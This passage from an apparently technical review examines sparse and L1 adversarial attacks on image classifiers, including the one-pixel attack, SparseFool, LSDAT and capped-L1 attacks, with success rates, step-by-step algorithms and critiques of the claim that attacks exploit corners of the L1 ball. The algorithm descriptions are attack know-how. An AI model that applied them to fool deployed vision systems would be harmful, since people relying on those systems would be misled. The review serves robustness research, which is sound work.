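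Shafahi and colleagues also prove a theorem for L1. With U = 10, it guarantees a successful perturbation with an L1 norm of at most about 50 for 99% of the images. The theorem does not specify how many coordinates this perturbation changes, and it may not be the same perturbation as the one that changes 153 coordinates.

### The one-pixel attack

The best-known evidence that very few changes can fool a network is *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017). The attack uses only the network's class probabilities. It starts with 400 candidates, each with a pixel's position and a new colour. In each of up to 100 rounds, it combines existing candidates to create 400 new ones, and each new candidate replaces its predecessor if it fools the network better.

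In the headline result, changing one pixel fooled three networks on 63.5% to 72.9% of 500 CIFAR-10 images. These images came from a version of the test set on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, that includes blurred, rotated and noisy copies. The networks had misclassified some of the images before any pixel was changed, and for those the predicted class was used in place of the correct one. On correctly classified images from the original test set, the success rates were 22.6% to 35.2%, so the claim that one pixel is enough for most images depends on the Kaggle version.

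The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* cites a different figure, 70.97%, from an early version of the work. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) gives 42–71% for this type of search on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which excludes the lower rates that Su and colleagues report for both datasets.

Later tests used other networks. Vargas and Su (2019) repeated the attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*. *Pixle* (2022) introduces a different pixel attack and also reruns the original attack with five pixels instead of one.

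| Source | Images | Network | Pixels | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | three networks | 1 | 63.5–72.9% |
| Su and colleagues | CIFAR-10, original | three networks | 1 | 22.6–35.2% |
| Su and colleagues | ImageNet | AlexNet | 1 | 16.0% |
| Vargas and Su | CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 1 | 59% |
| Vargas and Su | CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 1 | 33% |
| *Pixle* | CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 5 | 84.5% |
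| *Pixle* | CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 5 | 64.7% |
| *Pixle* | TinyImageNet | ResNet50 | 5 | 21.0% |

The attack did worse on ResNet than on the older LeNet and VGG networks, and on larger images. Su and colleagues used the same search effort on ImageNet, although its images have about 50 times as many pixels, so some of the failures may be due to the limited search. Attacks allowed to change more pixels have since become much stronger.

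Even a successful one-pixel attack is not strong evidence for the corner claim. The perturbation usually changes all three of the pixel's coordinates, which puts it on a triangular face of the L1 ball rather than at a corner. On the Kaggle images, the average change per colour channel was about half the full range, or an L1 norm of roughly 1.4 to 1.7. The attack was not designed to minimise that norm, so a smaller perturbation spread over more pixels may also have worked.

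A proof that no three-pixel attack can succeed has to cover more than 178 million sets of pixels in a 32 by 32 image, and each pixel can take many colours. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) therefore proves robustness for larger groups of pixels, chosen so that every small set lies inside at least one group.

### How rare successful perturbations are

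The attacks above show that some images have at least one successful change. Vargas and Su tested how much the position of the change matters. For each image on which the one-pixel attack had succeeded, they made the same colour change at a randomly chosen pixel. This worked for only 4.9% of the images on LeNet and 3.1% on ResNet. The same change at a pixel next to the original one worked for 33.1% and 31.3%.

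Pixels where a one-pixel attack succeeds tend to cluster. Vargas and Su attribute this to the network's early layers, whose units each respond to a small patch of the image, so neighbouring pixels affect many of the same units. They also traced the effects of single-pixel changes through a ResNet. In one successful attack, the effect spread until it strongly influenced more than a quarter of the last layer they plotted. But the effects of some failed attacks spread as strongly, including one that lowered the network's confidence only from 100% to 99%.

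Su and colleagues used a random search as a baseline, and it fooled the three networks on 49.7%, 41.7% and 15.6% of the Kaggle images. These rates could have provided another measure of how rare successful changes are, but they describe the search's effort both as 100 tries per image and as 80,000 evaluations. Successful changes are common on many images if the search took 100 tries, but may be very rare if it took 80,000.

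*How many perturbations break this model?* measures how rare successful L∞ and L2 perturbations are, using a quantity called adversarial sparsity. "Sparsity" here refers to that rarity, not to the number of coordinates a perturbation changes. For L∞, the method picks a random corner of the ball, which fixes the sign of every change. It then lets an attack set randomly chosen coordinates and records how many the attack needs to succeed. The more coordinates it needs, the rarer successful perturbations are.

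On an undefended ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average was 56.8 of the 3,072 coordinates, with a budget of 8/255. If successful corners were scattered evenly and the attack never missed one, fewer than one corner in $10^{16}$ would succeed. Yet the ordinary attack, which can choose all the signs, succeeded on every image. Successful perturbations are probably clustered, so the fraction is only a rough estimate.

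For adversarially trained networks, the average was between 202 and 277, measured only on images that remained vulnerable. Higher robust accuracy did not always mean a higher average. One ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 47.2% and an average of 277, while a much larger network had 65.8% and 202. A defence can also make successful perturbations rarer without protecting any image from the strongest attack. Compressing images as JPEGs before classification raised the undefended network's average from 56.8 to 80.9, but its robust accuracy stayed at 0%.

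## SparseFool and LSDAT, two attacks that assume a flat boundary

A sparse perturbation can fool a network without being a corner of the L1 ball, so an attack that returns sparse perturbations may not work for the reason its designers give. SparseFool and LSDAT both start from the geometric picture and treat the decision boundary as flat near the image. SparseFool is white-box and uses the gradient at a nearby boundary point to choose which coordinates to change. LSDAT is label-only and copies details from another image.

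### Measurements of curvature near images

Modas and colleagues base SparseFool on earlier findings that the boundaries of deep networks have low mean curvature near natural images. Curvature describes how quickly a surface bends away from its tangent plane. A circle of radius 2, for example, has a curvature of 1/2. If F is the difference between the scores of the two classes that meet at the boundary, the curvature along a direction v in the tangent plane is

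$$\kappa(v) = \frac{v^{T} H v}{\|v\|_2^2\,\|\nabla F\|_2},$$

where ∇F is the gradient of F and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The mean curvature is the average over a full set of perpendicular directions in the tangent plane.

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured these curvatures for LeNet and NiN, two networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 images, they found the nearest boundary point in L2 distance and computed the curvature there in every direction. Most values were close to zero, but the boundary was clearly curved in a few directions. The boundary near other images also curved in the directions found from 100 training images.

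A boundary can have low mean curvature without being flat. If 10 of 3,071 directions have a curvature of 1 and the rest have none, the mean is only 0.003. The curved directions also matter most to an attacker. Fawzi and colleagues took the 200 most curved shared directions and measured how much of a perturbation lay within them. For random noise, that part was 25% as long as the whole perturbation, but for adversarial perturbations it was 64% as long on LeNet and 60% on NiN.

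*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018), which Modas and colleagues also cite, points out that the curvature of a shared direction is a mean over many boundary points. Bends of opposite sign at different points can therefore cancel.

More recent measurements show the same contrast between directions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, looked for the shortest perturbation that crosses the boundary, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on. On CIFAR-10 networks, the boundary curved more within the space spanned by these perturbations than within comparable random spaces. The training method affected curvature much more than the architecture did, and adversarial training made the boundary flatter.

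Curvature can favour or disfavour corners, depending on which way the boundary bends. Both studies find that ordinary networks tend to have negative curvature. By the formula above, with F positive on the image's side, negative curvature means the boundary bends around the image, which favours corners. However, Paiton and colleagues describe their sign convention ambiguously, so their result may not support the same conclusion. Fawzi and colleagues also found that classes are not convex overall. On ImageNet, random blends of two images from one class stayed in that class about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more usually did not.

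These studies measure curvature around the point that an L2 attack would reach. A one-coordinate change runs almost parallel to the boundary and crosses it much farther from the input. With the normally distributed weights used earlier, it crosses at about 15 times the L2 distance r.

Suppose the boundary bends away from the image in this direction with radius of curvature R. After a change of size t, the image has moved about t/15 towards the boundary, while the boundary has receded by about t²/(2R). The difference is at most about R/440, so if R is less than 440r, no change to this coordinate alone can reach the boundary. Such a gentle bend would barely affect an L2 attack, which goes straight to the nearest point. Evidence that a boundary is flat enough for L2 attacks therefore doesn't show that it is flat enough for corners.

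### How SparseFool finds a perturbation

SparseFool replaces the boundary with a plane, finds the smallest L1 change that reaches the plane, and checks whether the network's prediction has changed.

1. It runs DeepFool, an L2 attack that repeatedly approximates the network by a linear classifier and moves the image to the resulting boundary. DeepFool stops as soon as the class changes, so its final point lies just beyond the true boundary.
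2. At that point, SparseFool computes the gradient of the new class's score minus the gradient of the original class's score. This vector, w, is perpendicular to the boundary. The plane through the point and perpendicular to w stands in for the boundary.
3. Starting again from the image, it moves the coordinate with the largest absolute weight in w towards the plane. If the coordinate reaches 0 or 1 first, SparseFool leaves it there and moves the coordinate with the next largest weight, until the image reaches the plane.
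4. If the network still predicts the original class, SparseFool returns to step 1 with the altered image.

Step 3 is the greedy filling rule, except that it stops when it reaches the plane instead of when a budget runs out. The result is exact for the plane, so any error comes from replacing the boundary with a plane.

A single pass also produces a corner of the allowed set whose L1 budget equals the perturbation's L1 norm, because it leaves at most one changed coordinate strictly between 0 and 1. The result of several passes may not be a corner, since each pass can leave a different coordinate between those limits.

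Modas and colleagues built the pixel limits into the solver because a simpler attack had failed without them. By the dual-norm result, the point on a plane nearest to the image in L1 distance differs from it in one coordinate, so an L1 version of DeepFool can change one coordinate per step. This version fooled VGG-16, an ImageNet network, on almost 100% of images while changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. But many of the new values were outside the valid range, and clipping them afterward reduced the success rate to 13%. Clipping during the attack did not help either.

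The failed attack is also relevant to the corner claim. It had no pixel limits, so on a linear classifier it would have needed to change only one coordinate. It changed 19 pixels on average, so it took at least 19 steps on average, which suggests that the network was far from linear over the distance that a large one-coordinate change has to cover.

SparseFool often needs more than one pass, although one was expected to be enough. The SparseFool paper explains that the boundary is only locally flat, so a large change to a few coordinates can move the image to where the plane no longer matches the boundary. Each new pass fits another plane near the altered image.

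SparseFool was also more reliable when it aimed beyond the estimated boundary. A parameter λ sets how far the target plane lies from the current image, as a multiple of the distance to the boundary point. With λ near 1, the perturbations are sparser, but the attack fools the network less often and takes longer. The experiments used λ = 1 on MNIST and λ = 3 on CIFAR-10. If the boundary were flat, λ = 3 would make the L1 norm at least three times as large as necessary. SparseFool's perturbations on CIFAR-10 are therefore not good estimates of the smallest L1 perturbation.

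### SparseFool's results and later comparisons

Modas and colleagues compared SparseFool with two earlier sparse attacks, JSMA and the one-pixel attack. JSMA chooses pixels by a saliency score, a gradient-based estimate of how much each pixel matters. For the one-pixel attack, they increased the number of pixels until it succeeded. The table converts their median percentages into numbers of pixels.

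| Dataset and network | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 13 pixels, 0.14 s | 38 pixels, 0.66 s | 74 pixels, 310 s |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 11 pixels, 0.34 s | 23 pixels, 6.3 s | 1.5 pixels, 103 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 13 pixels, 0.69 s | 40 pixels, 8.7 s | 2 pixels, 167 s |

All three attacks changed the prediction on more than 95% of images, although the one-pixel attack was so slow that Modas and colleagues ran it on only 100 images. SparseFool was the fastest on every network, but on CIFAR-10 it changed about seven times as many pixels as the one-pixel attack, which uses no gradients and does not assume a flat boundary.

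They attribute the gap to solving an approximate L1 problem instead of the L0 problem, and expect the approximation to be best for images close to the boundary. The overshoot probably widened the gap. The pixel limits probably did too, because an L1 attack can choose a steep coordinate with little room to change over a flatter one with more. The results support the idea that changing a few pixels is enough, but approximating the boundary with a plane does not reliably find the fewest pixels.

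On ImageNet, SparseFool fooled four networks on all 4,000 test images. It changed a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels and took 5 to 10 seconds per image. As a control, Modas and colleagues set the same number of randomly chosen values in each colour channel to black or white. This changed the prediction on only 9.6% to 18.2% of images, so the choice of pixels matters.

The same control puts the transfer results in perspective. Modas and colleagues created perturbations for one network and tested them on others.

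| Perturbations made for | Tested on VGG-16 | Tested on ResNet-101 | Tested on DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100% | 10.8% | 8.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 25.3% | 100% | 12.1% |
| DenseNet-161 | 28.2% | 17.5% | 100% |
| Random values | 18.2% | 13.2% | 14.5% |

They conclude that the perturbations transfer only to some extent, and better from larger networks to smaller ones. But in three of the six pairings, transferred perturbations fooled the second network less often than random black and white values did. The comparison is not exact, because the random values are extreme and their number varies by network. Still, it suggests the pixels SparseFool chooses are mostly specific to one network.

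SparseFool also worked against an adversarially trained network, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained against L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, which had an accuracy of 82.17% without an attack. It still changed every prediction, but the median number of pixels it changed rose from 13 to 25, while the average time fell from 0.69 to 0.3 seconds. Modas (2022), in his doctoral thesis *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, attributes the shorter time to the flatter boundaries of adversarially trained networks, which a plane approximates better. Paiton and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. A flatter boundary can also be farther away, so the attack can finish sooner even though it changes more pixels.

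The original paper calls the increase from 13 to 25 pixels slight and concludes that L∞ training does not significantly improve robustness to sparse perturbations. That conclusion may be too strong, since the pixel count nearly doubled. Because SparseFool does not find the sparsest perturbations, the figures also do not measure how much the true minimum changed.

Later attacks found sparser perturbations. In an ImageNet test without a cap on the change per pixel, *GreedyFool* (2020) reports a median of 27 changed pixels, compared with 80.5 for SparseFool. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) finds that gradient masking is common across sparse attacks. Given enough iterations, Sparse-RS, a random search that uses only the network's output scores, outperformed the earlier white-box attacks on networks trained against L∞ or L0 perturbations. SparseFool made sparse attacks practical on large images, but its pixel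 counts are upper bounds on the number of pixels an attacker needs.

### How LSDAT moves between images

A label-only attacker can't compute the gradients that SparseFool needs. *GeoDA* (2020) instead estimates the plane from queries, and it also relies on the boundary having low curvature near images. It adds random noise to a point on the boundary many times and records which noisy copies change class. It then flips the sign of the noise vectors that left the class unchanged and averages all the vectors. If the boundary is nearly flat there, the average is roughly perpendicular to the boundary. GeoDA then searches for a small perturbation that reaches the estimated plane. Its convergence proof covers L2 perturbations but not sparse ones, and *CGBA* (2023) notes that GeoDA becomes less effective when the boundary is sufficiently curved.

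LSDAT does not estimate the plane at all. It splits an image X into a low-rank part L and a sparse part S by solving

$$\min_{L,S}\; \text{rank}(L) + \lambda\|S\|_0 \quad \text{with } X = L + S,$$

where λ controls how sparse S is. The rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build all the rows of the image. A sky that changes only from top to bottom has rank 1, because every row is a multiple of the same row. In a photograph of a bird against this sky, the low-rank part would contain most of the sky and the sparse part much of the bird's outline. Since the problem is hard to solve directly, the usual approach replaces the rank and the L0 count with convex substitutes, and the substitute for the count is the L1 norm.

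The attack also needs a donor, an image that belongs to a different class. LSDAT splits both images once and then replaces the original's sparse part with the donor's, a step at a time. Writing $S_o$ and $S_a$ for the sparse parts of the original and the donor, the perturbation after i steps of size α is

$$\delta = i\alpha\,(S_a - S_o),$$

before LSDAT reduces it to fit the budget. For an L0 budget of k, it keeps the k largest changes and discards the rest. It then adds the result to the original image and queries the label. If no step succeeds, it tries another donor, up to 100 in the main tests.

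For example, let $S_o$ = (0, 0.4, 0, 0) and $S_a$ = (0.3, 0, 0, −0.2). A full step produces the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0, −0.2), which removes the original's detail and adds the donor's. With a budget of k = 2, LSDAT would keep only the changes of 0.3 and −0.4.

One version of the attack picks donors at random. Another keeps a dictionary of donors that have already succeeded and tries the most successful ones first, starting with those that worked on the same class.

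### The comparison with GeoDA

The preprint appeared in 2021. After peer review, *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* accepted the paper in January 2023 and published it as *Low-Rank and Sparse Decomposition for Low-Query Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Esmaeili, Edraki and colleagues, 2023). The published version keeps the corner claim.

LSDAT's main sparse test uses 500 ImageNet images that ResNet-50 classifies correctly. With changes limited to 0.5% of the coordinates, LSDAT fooled the network on about 50% of images with fewer than 25 queries on average, compared with about 30% for GeoDA with 500 queries. LSDAT led by up to 21.2 percentage points at this limit and 17 points when both attacks could change 1% of the coordinates.

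The average number of queries covers only successful attacks, so it understates how many LSDAT uses. If each of 100 donors gets two queries, as in one of the paper's other tests, every failed attack uses 200. At a success rate of 50%, the average over all images would then be about 110 queries. That is still well below GeoDA's 500, but the difference is no longer a factor of 20.

LSDAT did worse in a separate test in the same paper, fooling ResNet-50 on just over 35% of images at 0.5% of coordinates, with an average of nearly 200 queries. The settings may differ, so the 50% figure may not carry over to other configurations. At 5% of coordinates, LSDAT fooled the network on 90% of images with fewer than 60 queries on average.

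LSDAT was less effective on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which had a robust accuracy of 43% under a PGD attack. It still caused more misclassifications than GeoDA, with far fewer queries. The dictionary version caused slightly fewer misclassifications than the version with random donors. Esmaeili and colleagues suggest that adversarial training changes the shape of the boundary, which makes donors with only a few past successes less reliable.

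### Where the corner argument breaks down

Esmaeili and colleagues argue that a growing L1 ball is likely to meet the boundary at a corner, and that the direction from the original's sparse part to the donor's leads to such a corner. They call the perturbation a vertex of the L1 ball because it is sparse.

But a perturbation at a corner of the plain L1 ball changes only one coordinate. The perturbation in the example changes three, so it lies inside a triangular face. Changing 0.5% of the coordinates in a 224 by 224 colour image means changing about 750, so that perturbation lies inside a face with about 750 corners.

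The argument also involves the slice of the L1 ball that contains only combinations of the two sparse parts. In the example, a combination $aS_o + bS_a$ has an L1 norm of 0.4|a| + 0.5|b|, so the slice is a diamond. Its corners lie in the directions of $S_o$ and $S_a$, and the direction $S_a - S_o$ passes through the interior of an edge. If the two sparse parts overlap, this direction can lead to a corner of the slice only if they have the same nonzero value at some coordinate. Even then, that corner need not be a corner of the full ball.

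Pixel limits offer another possible defence of the claim, but an incomplete one. A large step could push almost all the changed coordinates to 0 or 1, which would put the perturbation near a corner of the allowed set. If 750 coordinates move by half their range on average, that corner belongs to a ball with an L1 budget of 375, and the argument does not establish that this is the smallest ball to touch the boundary.

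The paper's mathematical analysis doesn't close the gap. It first assumes that the boundary is approximately linear in a small neighbourhood containing both the original and the donor. This is a strong assumption, because the two images usually show different things and may be far apart. A larger pool of donors makes a suitable one more likely, but Esmaeili and colleagues don't measure how often the assumption holds.

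Esmaeili and colleagues then consider every combination of the four parts $L_o$, $S_o$, $L_a$ and $S_a$, looking for the one that changes few coordinates, points towards the donor and ends close to it. With enough weight on sparsity, the low-rank parts drop out. To separate the remaining terms, they assume that combinations of the sparse parts are perpendicular to the difference between the low-rank parts, which the decomposition does not guarantee.

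Finally, the LSDAT paper replaces the L0 count with a penalty built from L2 norms and concludes that the best direction is $S_a - S_o$. The L2 ball has no corners, so this step does not use the property the geometric argument depends on. More importantly, the quantity being minimised does not include the classifier's scores, so the result gives a reason to move towards the donor's sparse part but does not show that this path crosses the boundary sooner than others.

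The experiments do not test the corner claim either, because they limit the L0 count, the L2 norm or the L∞ norm, but never the L1 norm. Success at an L0 budget of 0.5% shows that changing about 750 coordinates can fool the network, and that an attacker who sees only labels can often find such a change quickly. It does not show whether a perturbation with a smaller L1 norm exists, or whether that perturbation is a corner. LSDAT also takes large steps under L0 budgets and stops at the first success, so it may go well past the smallest successful change even along its own path.

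Some of LSDAT's successes may not depend on the sparse parts. LSDAT fooled ResNet-50 on 24.4% of images with one query and 1% of the coordinates. In the SparseFool experiments, random black and white values fooled ResNet-101 on 13.2% of images with a smaller share of the coordinates. The networks and test images differ, so these rates are only roughly comparable. A direct test would compare LSDAT with random perturbations that use the same number of coordinates and get as many attempts as LSDAT has donors.

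A few donors account for most of the successes, at least under an L2 budget. In a test of the dictionary version on 500 images, one donor produced 46.8% of the 384 successful attacks, and the top five produced 86.7%. These figures exaggerate the top donors' advantage because the attack first tries donors that have already worked. Still, the top donor's details fooled the network on about 180 images, which suggests that LSDAT exploits patterns that the network is broadly sensitive to.

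## Attacks with a cap on the change per coordinate

L1 attacks usually make a few large changes, but many smaller changes with the same total might fool a network just as well. Shirian and colleagues tested this by keeping the L1 budget fixed and limiting the change to each coordinate.

### The corners of the capped set

With a cap of c, the attacker may use any perturbation in the set

$$S_c = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_1 \le \varepsilon, \ |\delta_i| \le c \ \text{ and } \ 0 \le x_i + \delta_i \le 1 \text{ for every } i\}.$$

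A cap of c = 1 has no effect, because no pixel value can change by more than 1. Each lower cap allows a smaller subset of the perturbations allowed by the previous one.

A cap cuts off the corners of the allowed set, but the smaller set also has corners. The earlier test for a corner still applies, except that each coordinate's limit is now the cap or the end of the pixel range, whichever comes first. If the pixel range doesn't limit any coordinate and ε/c is a whole number k, every corner changes exactly k coordinates, each by c. *Near-Optimal and Tractable Estimation under Shift-Invariance* (2024) restates a theorem that there are $2^k\binom{d}{k}$ such corners. In three dimensions, k = 1 gives the 6 corners of the octahedron, k = 3 gives the 8 corners of the cube, and k = 2 gives a shape in between with 12 corners.

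The cap therefore sets a minimum number of coordinates that the attacker must change when using the whole budget. With a budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255, the minimum is 64 coordinates, or 2% of a CIFAR-10 image. With a budget of 20 and a cap of 4/255, it is 1,275 of the 150,528 coordinates in a 224 by 224 colour image, or less than 1%, so a perturbation can be sparse by most standards even under a tight cap.

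### When a cap is costly

A linear loss shows what the attacker gives up. Without a cap, and ignoring the pixel range, the best perturbation spends the whole budget on the steepest coordinate and gains ε times its absolute slope. With a cap of ε/k, it spreads the budget equally over the k steepest coordinates and gains ε times their average absolute slope. The share of the gain that survives is

$$\frac{\text{average of the } k \text{ largest absolute slopes}}{\text{largest absolute slope}}.$$

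The sum of the k largest absolute entries is a norm, which *On the Leibniz rule for random variables* (2016) calls the vector k-norm. Its dual norm is the larger of the L∞ norm and the L1 norm divided by k, so the dual norm's balls are the capped sets.

Suppose the budget is 1 and the cap is 0.25, so the attacker has to use four coordinates.

| Four largest absolute slopes | Gain without cap | Gain with cap | Share kept |
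|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4.8, 4.6, 4.4 | 5 | 4.7 | 94% |
| 5, 3, 2, 1 | 5 | 2.75 | 55% |
| 5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | 30% |

A cap weakens the attack only slightly when many coordinates are almost as sensitive as the most sensitive one, and a lot when one coordinate dominates. The 3,072 normally distributed weights from earlier lie between these extremes. With uniform room and a budget of 4, the attacker lowers the margin by about 3.3ε without a cap and 2.6ε with a cap of 16/255, or 80% as much. With 150,528 such weights, a budget of 20 and a cap of 4/255, the capped attack lowers the margin by about 75% as much as the uncapped one.

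The cap turns a success into a failure only on images whose margin lies between the capped and uncapped gains. If the budget is much larger than is needed for most images, few images lie in that range, so a cap that reduces the gain by a fifth can reduce the number of successes by much less than a fifth.

### FMN-L1

Shirian and colleagues applied the cap to l1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN-L1. The last of these is a MinNorm attack, which Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. It changes the size of the L1 ball as it searches:

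1. Until it finds a misclassified image, it estimates the remaining distance with the formula for a flat boundary, dividing the margin by the largest absolute slope. It adds this estimate to the current perturbation's L1 norm and uses the sum as the radius of the ball.
2. In every iteration, it takes a gradient step that lowers the margin, projects the result onto the ball and clips the pixel values to between 0 and 1.
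3. After the class changes, it shrinks the ball by a small percentage per iteration. If the image returns to its original class, it enlarges the ball slightly. These percentages fall during the run, so the perturbation settles near the boundary.

The attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it has found. On three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, its perturbations had median L1 norms of 3.04, 3.43 and 8.26, compared with 3.75, 4.29 and 8.62 for the boundary-following attack B&B. Pintor and colleagues tuned both attacks separately for each image. *HO-FMN* (2024), a version of the attack with interchangeable components, starts with an unlimited ball instead of an estimated radius.

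### How much success survives

The main experiment covers six networks without adversarial training: a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10, the same two architectures for CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), and ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 for ImageNet. Shirian and colleagues used all 10,000 test images from each CIFAR dataset and 1,000 from ImageNet, one per class. The main budgets were 4 on CIFAR and 20 on ImageNet. The caps ran from 64/255 down to 2/255, halving each time. Each attack ran for 100 iterations under its usual rules, except that it used the exact projection onto the capped set instead of its own.

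Each cell in the table covers one of the 18 combinations of attack and network. It gives the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate, and the success rates without and with that cap.

| Network | l1-APGD | SLIDE | FMN-L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16/255: 96.0% → 92.7% | 32/255: 90.8% → 88.6% | 16/255: 96.0% → 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 8/255: 96.9% → 93.0% | 32/255: 89.3% → 88.1% | 16/255: 96.4% → 95.0% |
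| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8/255: 97.5% → 93.9% | 32/255: 93.3% → 91.8% | 8/255: 96.2% → 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 2/255: 97.4% → 98.3% | 8/255: 91.4% → 87.3% | 2/255: 92.2% → 89.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255: 89.0% → 85.0% | 8/255: 86.3% → 83.4% | 8/255: 89.7% → 88.8% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4/255: 63.5% → 67.3% | 8/255: 71.1% → 68.3% | 16/255: 76.0% → 74.0% |

At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success. The largest change to any coordinate fell by a median of 80%, and effective support, the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm, nearly tripled. For the earlier example, (0.6, 0, −0.3, 0.2), effective support is 1.21/0.49, or about 2.5, slightly less than the number of coordinates that change, which is three.

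The 97% follows largely from the selection rule, which accepts only caps that keep at least 95% of the attack's success. The tightness of the caps is more informative. None is above 32/255, and the median is 8/255. If the attack has to keep 99% of its success, the median rises to 32/255, which is still only about an eighth of the pixel range.

At the lowest cap in the table, 2/255, an attack that uses its full L1 budget of 4 must change at least 510 coordinates, or 17% of the image. l1-APGD still fooled the CIFAR-100 WideResNet on 98.3% of images at this cap. Fooling this network seems to require neither large changes to individual coordinates nor a very small support.

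The capped and uncapped versions of SLIDE and FMN-L1 also differ in their projection, since the uncapped versions use the two-step one, but this probably matters little. Longer searches did not change the result for CIFAR-10's ResNet-18 either. With five runs instead of one, l1-APGD succeeded on 98.1% of images without a cap and 93.9% with a cap of 16/255.

Halving the budgets to 2 and 10 loosened the tightest acceptable cap in 10 of the 18 cases and left it unchanged in the other eight. Shirian and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives the attack more to redistribute. Under the linear model, the explanation appears to be spare budget instead. A larger budget slightly lowers the share of the gain that remains under a given cap, but the lost gain also matters for fewer images.

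### Equal totals and clipping afterwards

A capped attack could produce smaller changes just because it uses less of its budget. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues took each successful capped perturbation and reran the uncapped attack on the same image, using that perturbation's L1 norm as the budget. The table shows medians for l1-APGD.

| | Largest change, capped | Largest change, uncapped | Effective support, capped | Effective support, uncapped |
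|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, cap 16/255 | 0.063 | 0.306 | 90 | 37 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, cap 4/255 | 0.016 | 0.457 | 1,770 | 215 |

The uncapped reruns succeeded on 99.3% of these CIFAR-10 images and 97.0% of these ImageNet images. For most images, both a concentrated perturbation and a more evenly spread one work with the same total change. SLIDE showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

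The capped perturbations are also closer to the corners of their own set than the uncapped ones are to theirs. On CIFAR-10, using the full budget at the cap takes 64 coordinates, and the effective support was 90. Without a cap, using the full budget takes about nine coordinates, and the effective support was 37. The 31 largest changes in a typical capped perturbation held 48% of the total, close to the maximum of 49% for a perturbation that uses the whole budget. The largest 154, or 5% of the image, held almost 99%, so most of the perturbation was still on a small part of the image.

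Clipping a finished perturbation to the cap works much worse than searching within the cap. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a cap of 16/255, l1-APGD succeeded on 92% of images when it searched within the cap, but on only 47% when Shirian and colleagues clipped its uncapped perturbations. For FMN-L1, the success rate fell from 92% to 4%. Clipping removes part of the perturbation without using the freed L1 budget on other coordinates. FMN-L1 probably loses more than l1-APGD because it stops close to the boundary, where removing even a little of the perturbation restores the correct class.

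The more even perturbations also keep the image closer to the original as measured by LPIPS and DISTS, which use a neural network's internal features to estimate how different two images look. For l1-APGD on ResNet-50, the cap of 4/255 lowered the median LPIPS distance by 68% and the median DISTS distance by 62%. Shirian and colleagues did not test whether people notice the changes less.

### Why a tighter cap can raise success

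Two attack success rates in the main table are higher with the cap, and the largest increase occurs at a cap the table does not include. On ViT-B/16, l1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255.

Every perturbation that the capped attack found was also allowed in the uncapped attack, so the uncapped attack must have missed successful perturbations for at least 15% of the images. The cap may help because it makes the attack spread its early steps over more coordinates, which keeps each change in a range where the slope along that coordinate is more reliable.

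If the uncapped search causes the gap, repeating the search should narrow it. Shirian and colleagues checked this on 700 ImageNet images that ResNet-50 classifies correctly.

| Runs of l1-APGD | No cap | Cap of 64/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 94.4% |

The gap halved. After five runs, there were 18 images on which only the capped attack had succeeded and four on which only the uncapped one had. The test was not repeated on ViT-B/16, where the gap is much larger.

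A weak uncapped search also makes a cap appear to reduce the success rate by less than it does. On ViT-B/16, l1-APGD had a success rate of 67.3% with a cap of 4/255. This is 106% of its uncapped success rate but only 85% of the 78.8% it reached with a cap of 32/255. The 4/255 cap would therefore fail the 95% test if the 32/255 result were the baseline.

### Adversarially trained networks

Caps reduced attack success more for some adversarially trained networks. The table gives the tightest cap at which attacks kept at least 95% of their uncapped success, again with budgets of 4 and 20.

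| Network | Trained against | l1-APGD | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | L1 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | L1, L2 and L∞ | 64/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-S12 | L∞ | no cap | 64/255 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 | L∞ | no cap | 4/255 |

For both networks trained only against L∞ attacks, l1-APGD failed the 95% test at every cap below 1. This fits the training, which hardens a network against small changes spread over the whole image and so probably leaves it vulnerable to large changes to a few coordinates. If the cap is no larger than the L∞ budget used in training, the training was meant to resist every perturbation the cap allows.

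SLIDE's result with a cap of 4/255 on ImageNet is weak evidence to the contrary. Without a cap, SLIDE succeeded on only 44 (6.0%) of the 731 correctly classified images, while l1-APGD succeeded on 20.8%. SLIDE had probably missed many concentrated perturbations, so there were few successes that the cap could prevent.

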